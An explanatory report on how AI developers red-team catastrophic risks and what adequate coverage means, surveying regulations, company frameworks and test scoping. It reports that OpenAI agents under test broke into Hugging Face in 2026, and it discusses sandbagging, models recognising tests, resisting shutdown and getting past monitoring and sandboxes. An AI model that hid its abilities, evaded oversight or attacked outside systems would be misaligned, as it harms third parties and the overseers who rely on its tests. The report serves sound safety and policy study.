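# How fully AI developers red-team catastrophic risks, and what counts as adequate coverage

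## What is red-teaming, and what does it mean to cover a risk?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose so that its owner learns of the weaknesses before an enemy does. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use the word for attempts, by people or by AI, to make a model show dangerous abilities or behave harmfully. Some tests concern everyday problems such as insults or bad medical advice, and others concern possible catastrophes: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and models acting beyond human control. Developers usually describe the tests in a system card, the report they publish with a new model.

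A system card may state that the developer red-teamed the model for cyber risks. How informative that is depends on coverage, meaning how much of the possible harm the testers examined. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". No team can get that for a general-purpose model, as *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) points out, so coverage is always partial.

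### From war games to AI models

The "red" in red-teaming comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency brought it into computing by having independent evaluators pose as attackers and look for weak points in classified systems.

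Computer security has since settled on a fairly exact meaning. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *red team* as an authorised group that imitates a potential adversary's attack on an organisation to show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested red-teaming AI in 2018. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then, and a US presidential order had defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The government has since rescinded the order, but industry documents still use its phrase. One example is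 the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

The term "red-teaming" fits almost any test. Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises and a large body of research, and found no agreement on scope, structure or what would count as success. Some exercises had a narrow target such as national security, while others told testers only to look for "harmful" behaviour. Practice has not converged much since. In *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, presented at DEF CON 34, Ji and Shea-Blymyer still describe the reporting as inconsistent.

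### How it differs from computer security

A security red team first decides which adversary to imitate and agrees on rules of engagement, which limit what it may attack and how. It then targets the whole organisation, which can include the staff and the building as well as the software, whereas AI red teams mostly target the model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on security red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported the planning, scanning and vulnerability-analysis stages that are routine in security, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published papers, and companies may well do more than they publish.

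Another difference is that a programmer can often close a security hole with a small change to the code, while many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For example, researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on images that fool image classifiers. A few security flaws, such as the Spectre flaws in processors, are also hard to fix, but they are exceptions. Developers also struggle to explain why a model failed, because they cannot read its workings as they would read source code. When a failure appears only in rare situations, it is often unclear how to look for it.

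Sinha and colleagues reject the view that AI is different in kind and needs its own methods and institutions, because attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weak point is AI or ordinary software. That is a good argument when the danger is a break-in, but it is weaker for some catastrophic risks. If a model can teach a beginner to make a dangerous pathogen, no one has broken into anything, and the model may be working exactly as designed. In that case, the developer needs to know how capable the model is. If the worry is that a model will act against its developer's wishes, the software itself is the adversary, and the closest equivalent in security is a disloyal employee.

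### Three activities under one word

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model in its customer-service chat and worries about fraud. It could run three quite different kinds of test and call all of them red-teaming.

In a capability evaluation, the bank tests what the model can do, for example whether it can imitate a customer's writing style well enough to fool a clerk. Testers usually remove or reduce the model's refusals for these tests, since a refusal would hide the ability.

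A safeguard test instead checks whether someone can get harmful help from the model with its protections switched on. Testers try to trick the version of the product that customers will use.

Red-teaming can also be an open-ended search, in which the testers get time and access but no fixed target. The bank wants to find problems it hasn't thought of. For example, the model might greet a new customer with the previous customer's name.

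Each of these leaves the other questions open. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that testing early models without safety measures can reveal risks from new abilities, but would not necessarily expose gaps in the planned protections. OpenAI's white paper on outside testers, by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), likewise lists discovering new risks and stress-testing protections as separate purposes. Some organizations use "red-teaming" only for the adversarial work and call the rest evaluation. Company reports use the word more loosely, so readers have to check which activity took place.

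Four more terms go with these tests.

A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by which steps, and where an AI model would help them or act itself. For the bank, one threat model might describe a stranger who knows a customer's name and birthday and needs the assistant to change the phone number on file to get into the account. Without a threat model, testers can't tell which of the AI model's abilities matter.

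Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. A model that fails at a task after one plain request may succeed with better prompts, a search tool, some extra training (fine-tuning) or more computing time per answer. A capability evaluation with weak elicitation therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with only their other resources. To measure it, researchers typically assign people at random to a group with the model or a group with, for instance, only internet search, as the Frontier Model Forum describes for biology. Uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so the choice of comparison group matters as much as the model. A model that answers every question correctly can give almost no uplift if people can find the same answers just as quickly with a search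 engine.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger protections. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, these policies commonly require developers to evaluate a model's capabilities before adding protections and to analyze the remaining risk afterwards.

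### Breadth, depth and the conditions of the test

In the bank example, managers have specified four risk domains, or areas of possible harm: fraud, leaks of private data, unlawful discrimination and bad financial advice. Breadth is the share of these domains that the bank has tested at all. If it has tested only fraud, its breadth is one in four.

Depth is how many of the routes to harm within one domain the testers have tried, and how hard they tried each one. Suppose the bank's fraud department lists twenty routes. The testers pick one, in which a stranger asks to change the phone number on someone else's account, and write 500 versions of the request. The assistant refuses every time. The bank then reports: "We tested the model for fraud. In 500 attempts we found no failures." The report is true, but the testers never tried the other nineteen routes, which include refunds to the wrong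 card and requests for a higher spending limit.

The third dimension of coverage is the test conditions. All 500 requests were short English messages to last month's version of the model, with its safeguards on and without access to account records. The bank's customers may use a newer version, in another language, over a long conversation, with access to the records. If the bank considers two versions, five languages, short or long conversations, records or no records, and safeguards on or off, it has 80 settings for each route and 1,600 combinations for fraud alone, of which the testers covered one.

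A sensible bank wouldn't try all 1,600 combinations, because many hardly differ and a few probably account for most of the danger. The fraction tested also depends on how routes are counted, since splitting one route into three changes the total. So a percentage of routes tested means little without the full list of routes and the reasons for choosing which ones to test.

It also matters who writes the list. Kennedy and colleagues discuss the criticism that in-house teams favour the developer's own categories of harm over those that users would name, and that their members are too alike and insufficiently blinded. They propose recruiting testers from the public. The exercises they describe covered topics such as meal planning, travel advice, office software and cultural bias, where ordinary users know things that developers do not. It is much less clear that the public could identify routes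 to a biological weapon that a developer's list had missed.

Bengio and colleagues report that the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence what red-teaming finds, including which risks it addresses. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes are still limited to English.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the same idea mathematically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They write a threat model as (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the rule for what counts as a successful attack, *D* is the distribution of harmful requests that attackers might make, and *C* is the conditions, such as the attackers' resources and information. A published success rate estimates a quantity that depends on all three,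 so changing any one of them changes what the rate measures, even if its name stays the same.

Two teams can test the same model honestly and report very different success rates if they make different numbers of attempts per request. Suppose the model complies with a given request once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attempts are independent. A team that makes one attempt per request will measure a success rate of about 1%. A team that makes a hundred attempts per request and counts any success will measure 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

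### Why catastrophic risks are harder to cover

Testers have few past cases of catastrophes caused with the help of AI, such as epidemics, so they have to reason out how one could happen with little evidence to check their reasoning against. Feffer and colleagues found that people with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there, and that risk areas which are more complex to attack may stay completely untested. Catastrophic risks tend to be among the more complex ones. Fewer people are also qualified to test for them. While almost anyone can recognise an insult, it takes a specialist to judge whether an answer about virology is correct and useful.

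Testers also cannot carry the harmful act through to its end. They use substitutes, such as written questions, harmless laboratory work or practice networks, and infer from the results what would happen in the real case. That inference is often the weakest part of the evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Models also increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and may behave differently in them.

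Finally, developers cannot publish everything they find. As OpenAI acknowledges, a newly discovered way past a model's safeguards is useful to the people those safeguards are meant to stop. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, developers kept the specifics of national-security findings private. The bank could publish its twenty routes once it had dealt with them, but a list of routes to a weapon may be too sensitive to publish. If so, an outside reader can learn that the developer tested the domain, but not whether its testers tried one route or nineteen.

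## Which catastrophic risks are developers expected to test, and who decided?

AI developers mostly write their own lists of risk domains, as the bank in the earlier example did, though governments have published lists too since 2023. Nearly all the lists now include biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and most include some form of models escaping human control. They differ much more on whether to include manipulation and nuclear weapons, and on what a developer has to do about a listed risk.

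### From Washington to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made a set of voluntary commitments at the White House, and eight more companies joined in September. The first commitment was to red-team new models, using both their own staff and outsiders. In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promise "significant attention" to five areas, which are the same as in July:

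- "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as making it easier to develop, acquire or use weapons
- "Cyber capabilities", such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- "The effects of system interaction and tool use", including the control of physical systems
- Self-replication, in which a model makes copies of itself
- "Societal risks", for example bias and discrimination

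Neither nuclear weapons nor manipulation is among the five. The companies kept a lot of discretion. They had to give an area attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and only for major releases of models more powerful than the best they already had. The text set no minimum amount of testing, so a month of work by biologists and an afternoon of prompts could both count as significant attention. Stricter terms would have been hard to set in 2023, when the methods barely existed, and the text describes model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept these promises.

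Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, repeats much of the White House list's wording in its examples of "systemic" risks from the most capable models. Both lists include lower barriers to weapons, discovery of vulnerabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. The European version adds nuclear risks, disinformation and models that train other models.

The next international agreement was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments arranged and 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how it would tell whether a model was approaching a threshold. The commitments mention red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" but don't list them, so each company decides which threats those are.

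A few companies already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company frameworks later served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for the laws in California and New York. So the companies helped shape the rules that now apply to them. That is understandable, since they employed many of the people who had thought about the problem. But it also means that the lists of risks are not independent, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are complete.

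### The four risks in the EU Code

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, but it does not explain how. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that explanation. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting over nine months, according to their statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

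Appendix 1.4 of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code about these models, specifies four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear* (CBRN): a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
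- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, the developer first writes risk scenarios. For cyber offence, one might be a small criminal group using a model to shut down a hospital's network. The developer works out which steps the group could not manage by itself and tests whether the model can supply them. These evaluations must be at least state of the art, and the Code's examples of methods include question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and studies of human uplift. Testers have to put as much effort into elicitation as the criminals realistically could.

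The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour and the limits of the model's abilities. Testing teams need expertise in both AI and the risk itself, so a team for the hospital scenario would include someone who knows how intruders move through networks. Teams must also have adequate model access, computing power and time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test. The chapter is far more specific than the promises of 2023, but it sets no minimum number of scenarios and no pass mark, and "the state of the art" is only as demanding as the field's best practice at the time. That standard is fairly high for cyberattacks but low for manipulation, where few developers have published serious tests. A developer may also use a less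 advanced method if that is enough for the risk to be "conclusively ruled out".

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, but it must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means.

### Definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts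 to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

California's list is narrower than the EU Code's. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack on a hospital, that is cyber offence under the Code, but it may not count in California because the model must be acting without meaningful oversight to qualify. California's list also omits manipulation.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to be caused through a CBRN weapon or through a model's own conduct, if that conduct had no meaningful human intervention and would be a serious crime if a person did it. Lawmakers have since amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

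Neither law prescribes a test. In California, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and summarise the assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The New York bill of 2025 likewise required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail but let them choose the procedures. These are mainly disclosure laws, so a company that openly describes a weak test and then runs it complies with these provisions.

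### What the companies put on their own lists

The older of OpenAI's two policies, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), divides risks into two groups. OpenAI measures the "Tracked Categories" with every major release. These are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. "Research Categories" are areas where OpenAI is still working on threat models and tests. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, acting for long periods without direction, replicating and resisting shutdown, undermining safeguards, and "sandbagging", when a model performs differently in a test than in real use.

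The newer policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026 and exists to satisfy regulators. It covers the four risks in the EU Code, often in nearly the same words. Its definition of loss of control starts with the EU's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model and ends with California's list of crimes.

The two policies also set very different thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's 2026 policy uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 hospital patients would easily count as severe under the 2026 policy but fall far short of the framework's threshold.

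OpenAI promised to revise the older policy after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026 and its next model, Astra, turned out to be unusually good at hacking. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it judged the model under the existing framework. On September 28 it was still working on a framework for its new training rules, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By November 18, when *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) came out, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews between the stages of development but had not published a third version of the *Preparedness Framework*, so the published list of risks still seems to be the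 one from April 2025.

Anthropic revises its policy much more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was the fifth version that year. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, set thresholds for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, for models that could help make novel ones, for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, and for models that could automate research. The research threshold referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean that researchers would become twice as productive, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant twice the overall progress in AI capabilities, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). The wording matters because a company could well double its researchers' productivity before it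 doubled overall progress.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic tests for them. The company covers them in another document, which it wrote for California's law. This is deliberate. Anthropic describes the policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates it on the catastrophic risks that the company gives the highest priority, so readers can't rely on its best-known policy alone to learn what it tests.

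The other three companies each have one main framework. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, covers the widest range of risks of the five companies' main policies. Meta's first framework, in February 2025, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 added loss of control. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has two broad headings, malicious use and loss of control.

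| Policy | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control and self-improvement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy, replication and sandbagging under research | Left out |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | All four CBRN types, with priority for biological tests | Included | Included, with mostly exploratory risk tiers | Included, but with no risk tiers |
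| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026, since updated) | Chemical and biological | No threshold; covered in a separate document | Sabotage and automated research | Left out |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | All four CBRN types | Included | Automated AI research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | Included |
| Meta (April 2026) | Chemical and biological | Included | Included | Left out |
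| xAI (August 2025) | Mainly chemical and biological | Included | Included | Left out |

An entry in the table shows only that the company names the risk in its policy, not how thoroughly the company tests for it. The entries for manipulation illustrate the difference.

### The dispute over manipulation

OpenAI's original list of risks included manipulation, under the name "persuasion". The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, tracked it alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. For GPT-4o, released in 2024, OpenAI measured how much the model's articles and conversations changed people's opinions on political topics, and compared the results with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk from its text as "medium".

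In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category in its new framework. It did not move persuasion to the Research Categories, where it moved nuclear weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories, while others objected to parts of it.

OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risk doesn't meet the framework's criteria, which require harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. It said it would still prohibit the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and would investigate influence operations.

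By contrast, the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of its four risks that July, and Google DeepMind added it in September. A model reaches Google's threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result.

The EU's decision led OpenAI to bring harmful manipulation back into its written policy in 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls OpenAI's approach to this risk "exploratory". It sets out three risk tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better way to deal with many of these risks than evaluating the model beforehand.

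That argument holds for influence operations. Suppose someone uses a model to write 100,000 posts in which invented voters complain about a polling station. Each post could plausibly come from a real person, so testing the model's answers one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. The harm comes from the number of posts and the fake accounts, which a company can see only once people are using the product.

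OpenAI's argument is much weaker for persuasion in a private conversation. Before release, testers could use volunteers and harmless topics to measure much of a model's ability to talk a hospital's network administrator into handing over a password, or gradually convince a minister that an ally was planning an attack. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o was a step in this direction. The EU Code's definition explicitly covers high-stakes decision-makers. The examples in OpenAI's definition are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, where its argument is strongest.

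The rest of the dispute is about what counts as a catastrophe. A manipulated election might kill no one and do no measurable economic damage, so it would not meet OpenAI's 2025 threshold. The EU counts harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole as systemic risk, so the same election would clearly qualify. Testing can't settle this disagreement. The disagreement also doesn't fully explain OpenAI's choice, because Google requires severe harm too and still put manipulation on its list.

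### Justifying an exclusion

Some omissions are sensible. The bank could reasonably leave out discrimination if its assistant only gave opening hours. That reason would no longer apply once the bank let the assistant approve loans, and a good justification would include this condition in advance.

The most detailed published rules for including or excluding a domain are in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

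1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm would reach the level of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. *Net new*: people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
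5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm at once, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

Publishing the criteria is useful because outsiders can argue with them. The fixed date in the fourth criterion is also a good idea. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, each increase in risk might look small even as the total increase became very large.

The second criterion is harder to defend. A risk isn't smaller because it is hard to measure, and a list limited to measurable risks will omit the ones testers know least about. The Research Categories partly solve this, since OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for them. But it doesn't commit to measuring these risks with each release, and persuasion isn't one of the categories.

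OpenAI says that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The need for fissile material is a reason to think that a chatbot adds little danger. The secrecy prevents OpenAI from doing the whole test itself, but it isn't evidence of how much a model would help. The natural solution is to have people with security clearance run the test, and OpenAI does plan to work with US national security officials. The EU Code includes substitute tests for classified material among its methods.

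The burden of proof also differs between these systems. OpenAI lists a risk only if it meets all five criteria, while the EU Code lists four from the start, and a developer has to rule one out before doing less about it. The European approach seems better for possible catastrophes, because a developer that knows little about a risk has to learn more before dismissing it. The drawback is that companies may spend scarce expert time on a risk that turns out to be minor.

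A developer that leaves a domain out should at least publish the reason, the evidence for it, any other measure it relies on, and what change would make it reconsider. For the risks it accepts, OpenAI already documents why they are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold. It could do the same for the risks it excludes. For manipulation, that would mean showing how many influence operations its monitoring catches, and how early.

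### Risks that nobody has named

Even a well-justified list contains only the dangers that someone has thought of. The White House's 2023 list included self-replication but not sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during testing. OpenAI added sandbagging to its own list as a Research Category in 2025. Sandbagging matters for every other risk because it can make any capability evaluation understate what the model can do.

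The EU Code is meant to address this through the open-ended testing described above and a duty to look for systemic risks beyond the four. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy on the website of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how a company might write down this duty. Under the policy, the company assesses the four specified risks and then identifies any others that apply to the particular model. The rule is sensible but hard to check from outside, because a reader can't easily tell how thoroughly a company searched before reporting that it found no additional risks.

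Lists can also fail when a danger combines two entries. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had foreseen a similar danger in the cybersecurity part of its 2025 framework, which warns that a model with strong hacking skills that could also act alone for long periods might get past the company's monitoring and its sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain it. But hacking was a Tracked Category and long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, so OpenAI had committed to measuring just the hacking skills with each major release.

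Most of the policies also concentrate on what a model might do after release, but this harm occurred during a test. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, before the incident, its monitoring did not cover all of the training and testing in which models could use tools. The company now requires monitoring whenever its most capable models are trained or tested with tools. According to its November account, a model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

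## How do companies decide what to test within a risk area?

A company testing whether its model could help someone develop biological weapons, for example, still has to choose the routes to harm, the tasks, the testers and the version of the model. Ahmad and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI makes these choices for its campaigns with outside testers. Their examples are models such as GPT-4 and o1, so some of the practice has probably changed since. Anthropic and Google publish less than OpenAI about procedure and more about the threat models behind their tests.

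### From a threat model to a test

In the example of the bank with the AI assistant, the first step is a threat model. Ahmad and colleagues recommend starting each area of testing with the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The bank might answer that a stranger without technical skills could use an AI model to empty a customer's account.

The bank then splits the theft into stages. The stranger has to collect personal details, pass the identity check, change the phone number on file, transfer the money, and withdraw it before anyone notices. Published policies are often vaguer. Meta's 2025 framework describes mapping the causal pathways to a catastrophe, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for not specifying the individual steps precisely enough. The review suggests fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace which combinations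 of failures could cause an accident.

Next, the bank looks for stages where a model would remove an obstacle. Criminals can already buy personal details, and a chatbot can't collect cash from a machine, but a model might imitate a customer's writing well enough to get past the identity check. For cybersecurity and the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking where a model would change the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved.

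The bank can't rob its own customers to find out, so it needs a stand-in task. It could have the model imitate volunteers and count how often the messages fool a clerk. Stand-ins for a biological attack are harder to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a defensive exercise. Five biologists with PhDs, working with experts in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Anthropic wanted to see whether generalists with the model could match world-leading specialists, which is also what it wants to know about attackers.

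Some tests turn out to be poor stand-ins for the real task. For example, Anthropic plans to retire one automated biology test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

### Choosing the testers and their conditions

OpenAI's internal teams usually set the first priorities, because they know the early test results and what the model is likely to be good at. Outside experts then refine or broaden the list. This is efficient, but the experts start from the company's draft. Some have had more influence. OpenAI says on its *Red Teaming Network* page that it has worked with outside experts on the lists of risks for their own fields.

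The threat model also determines who should do the testing. If the concern is misuse by beginners, testing with a team of experts will give misleading results, because experts may get much more out of a model than beginners would. Anthropic used both experts and non-experts to test Mythos 5.1, and found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

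Ahmad and colleagues admit several problems with relying on human testers. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous. Thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can harm them psychologically. Testers with their own research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from early access. The process also takes a lot of time and money, so smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale.

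The team then needs access to a model. Versions without protections suit capability evaluations, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model without its later training is often harder to use and less helpful. A version with some of its protections lets testers check its refusals, although it will not behave like the finished product. The released product gives the most realistic results, but by then the public is already using it.

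Testers' instructions and tools also affect what gets tested. Testers looking for unknown risks often get open-ended instructions, while structured tests may fix the domain, the threat model and the format of the findings. API access lets testers run many attempts automatically, but a chat window better shows what ordinary users would experience.

Companies report these conditions unevenly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some methods, for example giving the model tools or letting it try a task many times. The institute found no information about elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

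The last decision is when to stop, and OpenAI's four published steps include no rule for it. They cover choosing the team, the model version and the instructions, then analysing the results. Without a rule, the release date is likely to determine when testing ends. The bank could decide in advance to test each route for at least five days, and to stop only if the last two days produced no new kind of failure. That would be only weak evidence that no failures remain, but the bank's managers could no longer end the tests just because they wanted to launch.

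### How Anthropic and Google set the scope

Anthropic has a separate threat model for each of its two weapons thresholds. CB-1 covers known weapons and people with basic technical training, while CB-2 covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams that would otherwise need rare experts. Anthropic also publishes which tests belong to which threat model, so readers can see why it ran a test and dispute the reason. For Mythos 5.1, three sets of automated tests addressed CB-1, two addressed CB-2, and the exercises with people covered both.

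In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of abilities that a model would need. That set becomes a capability threshold, which Google calls a "Critical Capability Level". Google DeepMind has also published a framework of the stages of a cyberattack.

Google's "early warning evaluations" test how close a model is to a threshold. Google sets an alert level below the threshold so that a model should trigger the alert before it can cross the threshold unnoticed between assessments. In its policy, Google assumes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers did. The exception is automated AI research, where Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does and may use its own pace of research as evidence.

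Both companies also say when they may test less. Anthropic may omit labor-intensive work such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. These rules save scarce expert time, but the companies must then rely on less intensive tests to detect that a model has changed.

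### What a coverage percentage can hide

Suppose a company lists four risk domains with five routes to harm in each. It considers three kinds of attacker: a beginner, a criminal gang and a government. It offers the model in four configurations: plain chat, chat with web search, an agent that can run code, and an agent that customers can also fine-tune. The safeguards can be on or off. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 480 combinations.

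The company runs thirty exercises, each testing two combinations that no other exercise tests, so it has tested 60 of the 480, or 12.5%. These 60 pair each of the twenty routes with each of the three attackers, always in plain chat with the safeguards off.

The company can now raise its percentage by rewriting the list:

| How the company counts | Combinations | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
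| Full list | 480 | 60 | 12.5% |
| Four configurations merged into one | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Safeguards on and off merged as well | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Full list, with each route split in two | 960 | 60 | 6.25% |

The testers did the same work in every row. Merging the three attackers instead would leave the figure at 12.5%, because the company tested all three and the 60 tested combinations would shrink to 20 of 160. The percentage rises when a company merges categories and has tested only some of them. A company therefore gets the highest percentage by using a list that omits whatever its testers ignored. Comparing two companies' percentages is meaningless unless they use the same list.

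A low percentage can also be adequate. Suppose the company had run the same 60 tests on the fine-tuned agent, the most capable configuration, instead of plain chat. If that agent can't help any attacker along any route, even with its safeguards off, then the weaker configurations shouldn't be able to either, and 60 good tests would be enough for all 480 combinations. The same 60 tests in plain chat would also cover 12.5% of the combinations, but they would leave the agents unexamined.

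### When the threat model is wrong

That shortcut fails if testers are wrong about which version is the most capable. Anthropic ran its red-teaming and uplift trials for Mythos 5.1 mainly on a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. It also made over-optimistic plans, and Anthropic thinks this fault may be worse than in the finished model. Anthropic believes the refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions, but they show that removing safeguards doesn't necessarily reveal a model's full ability.

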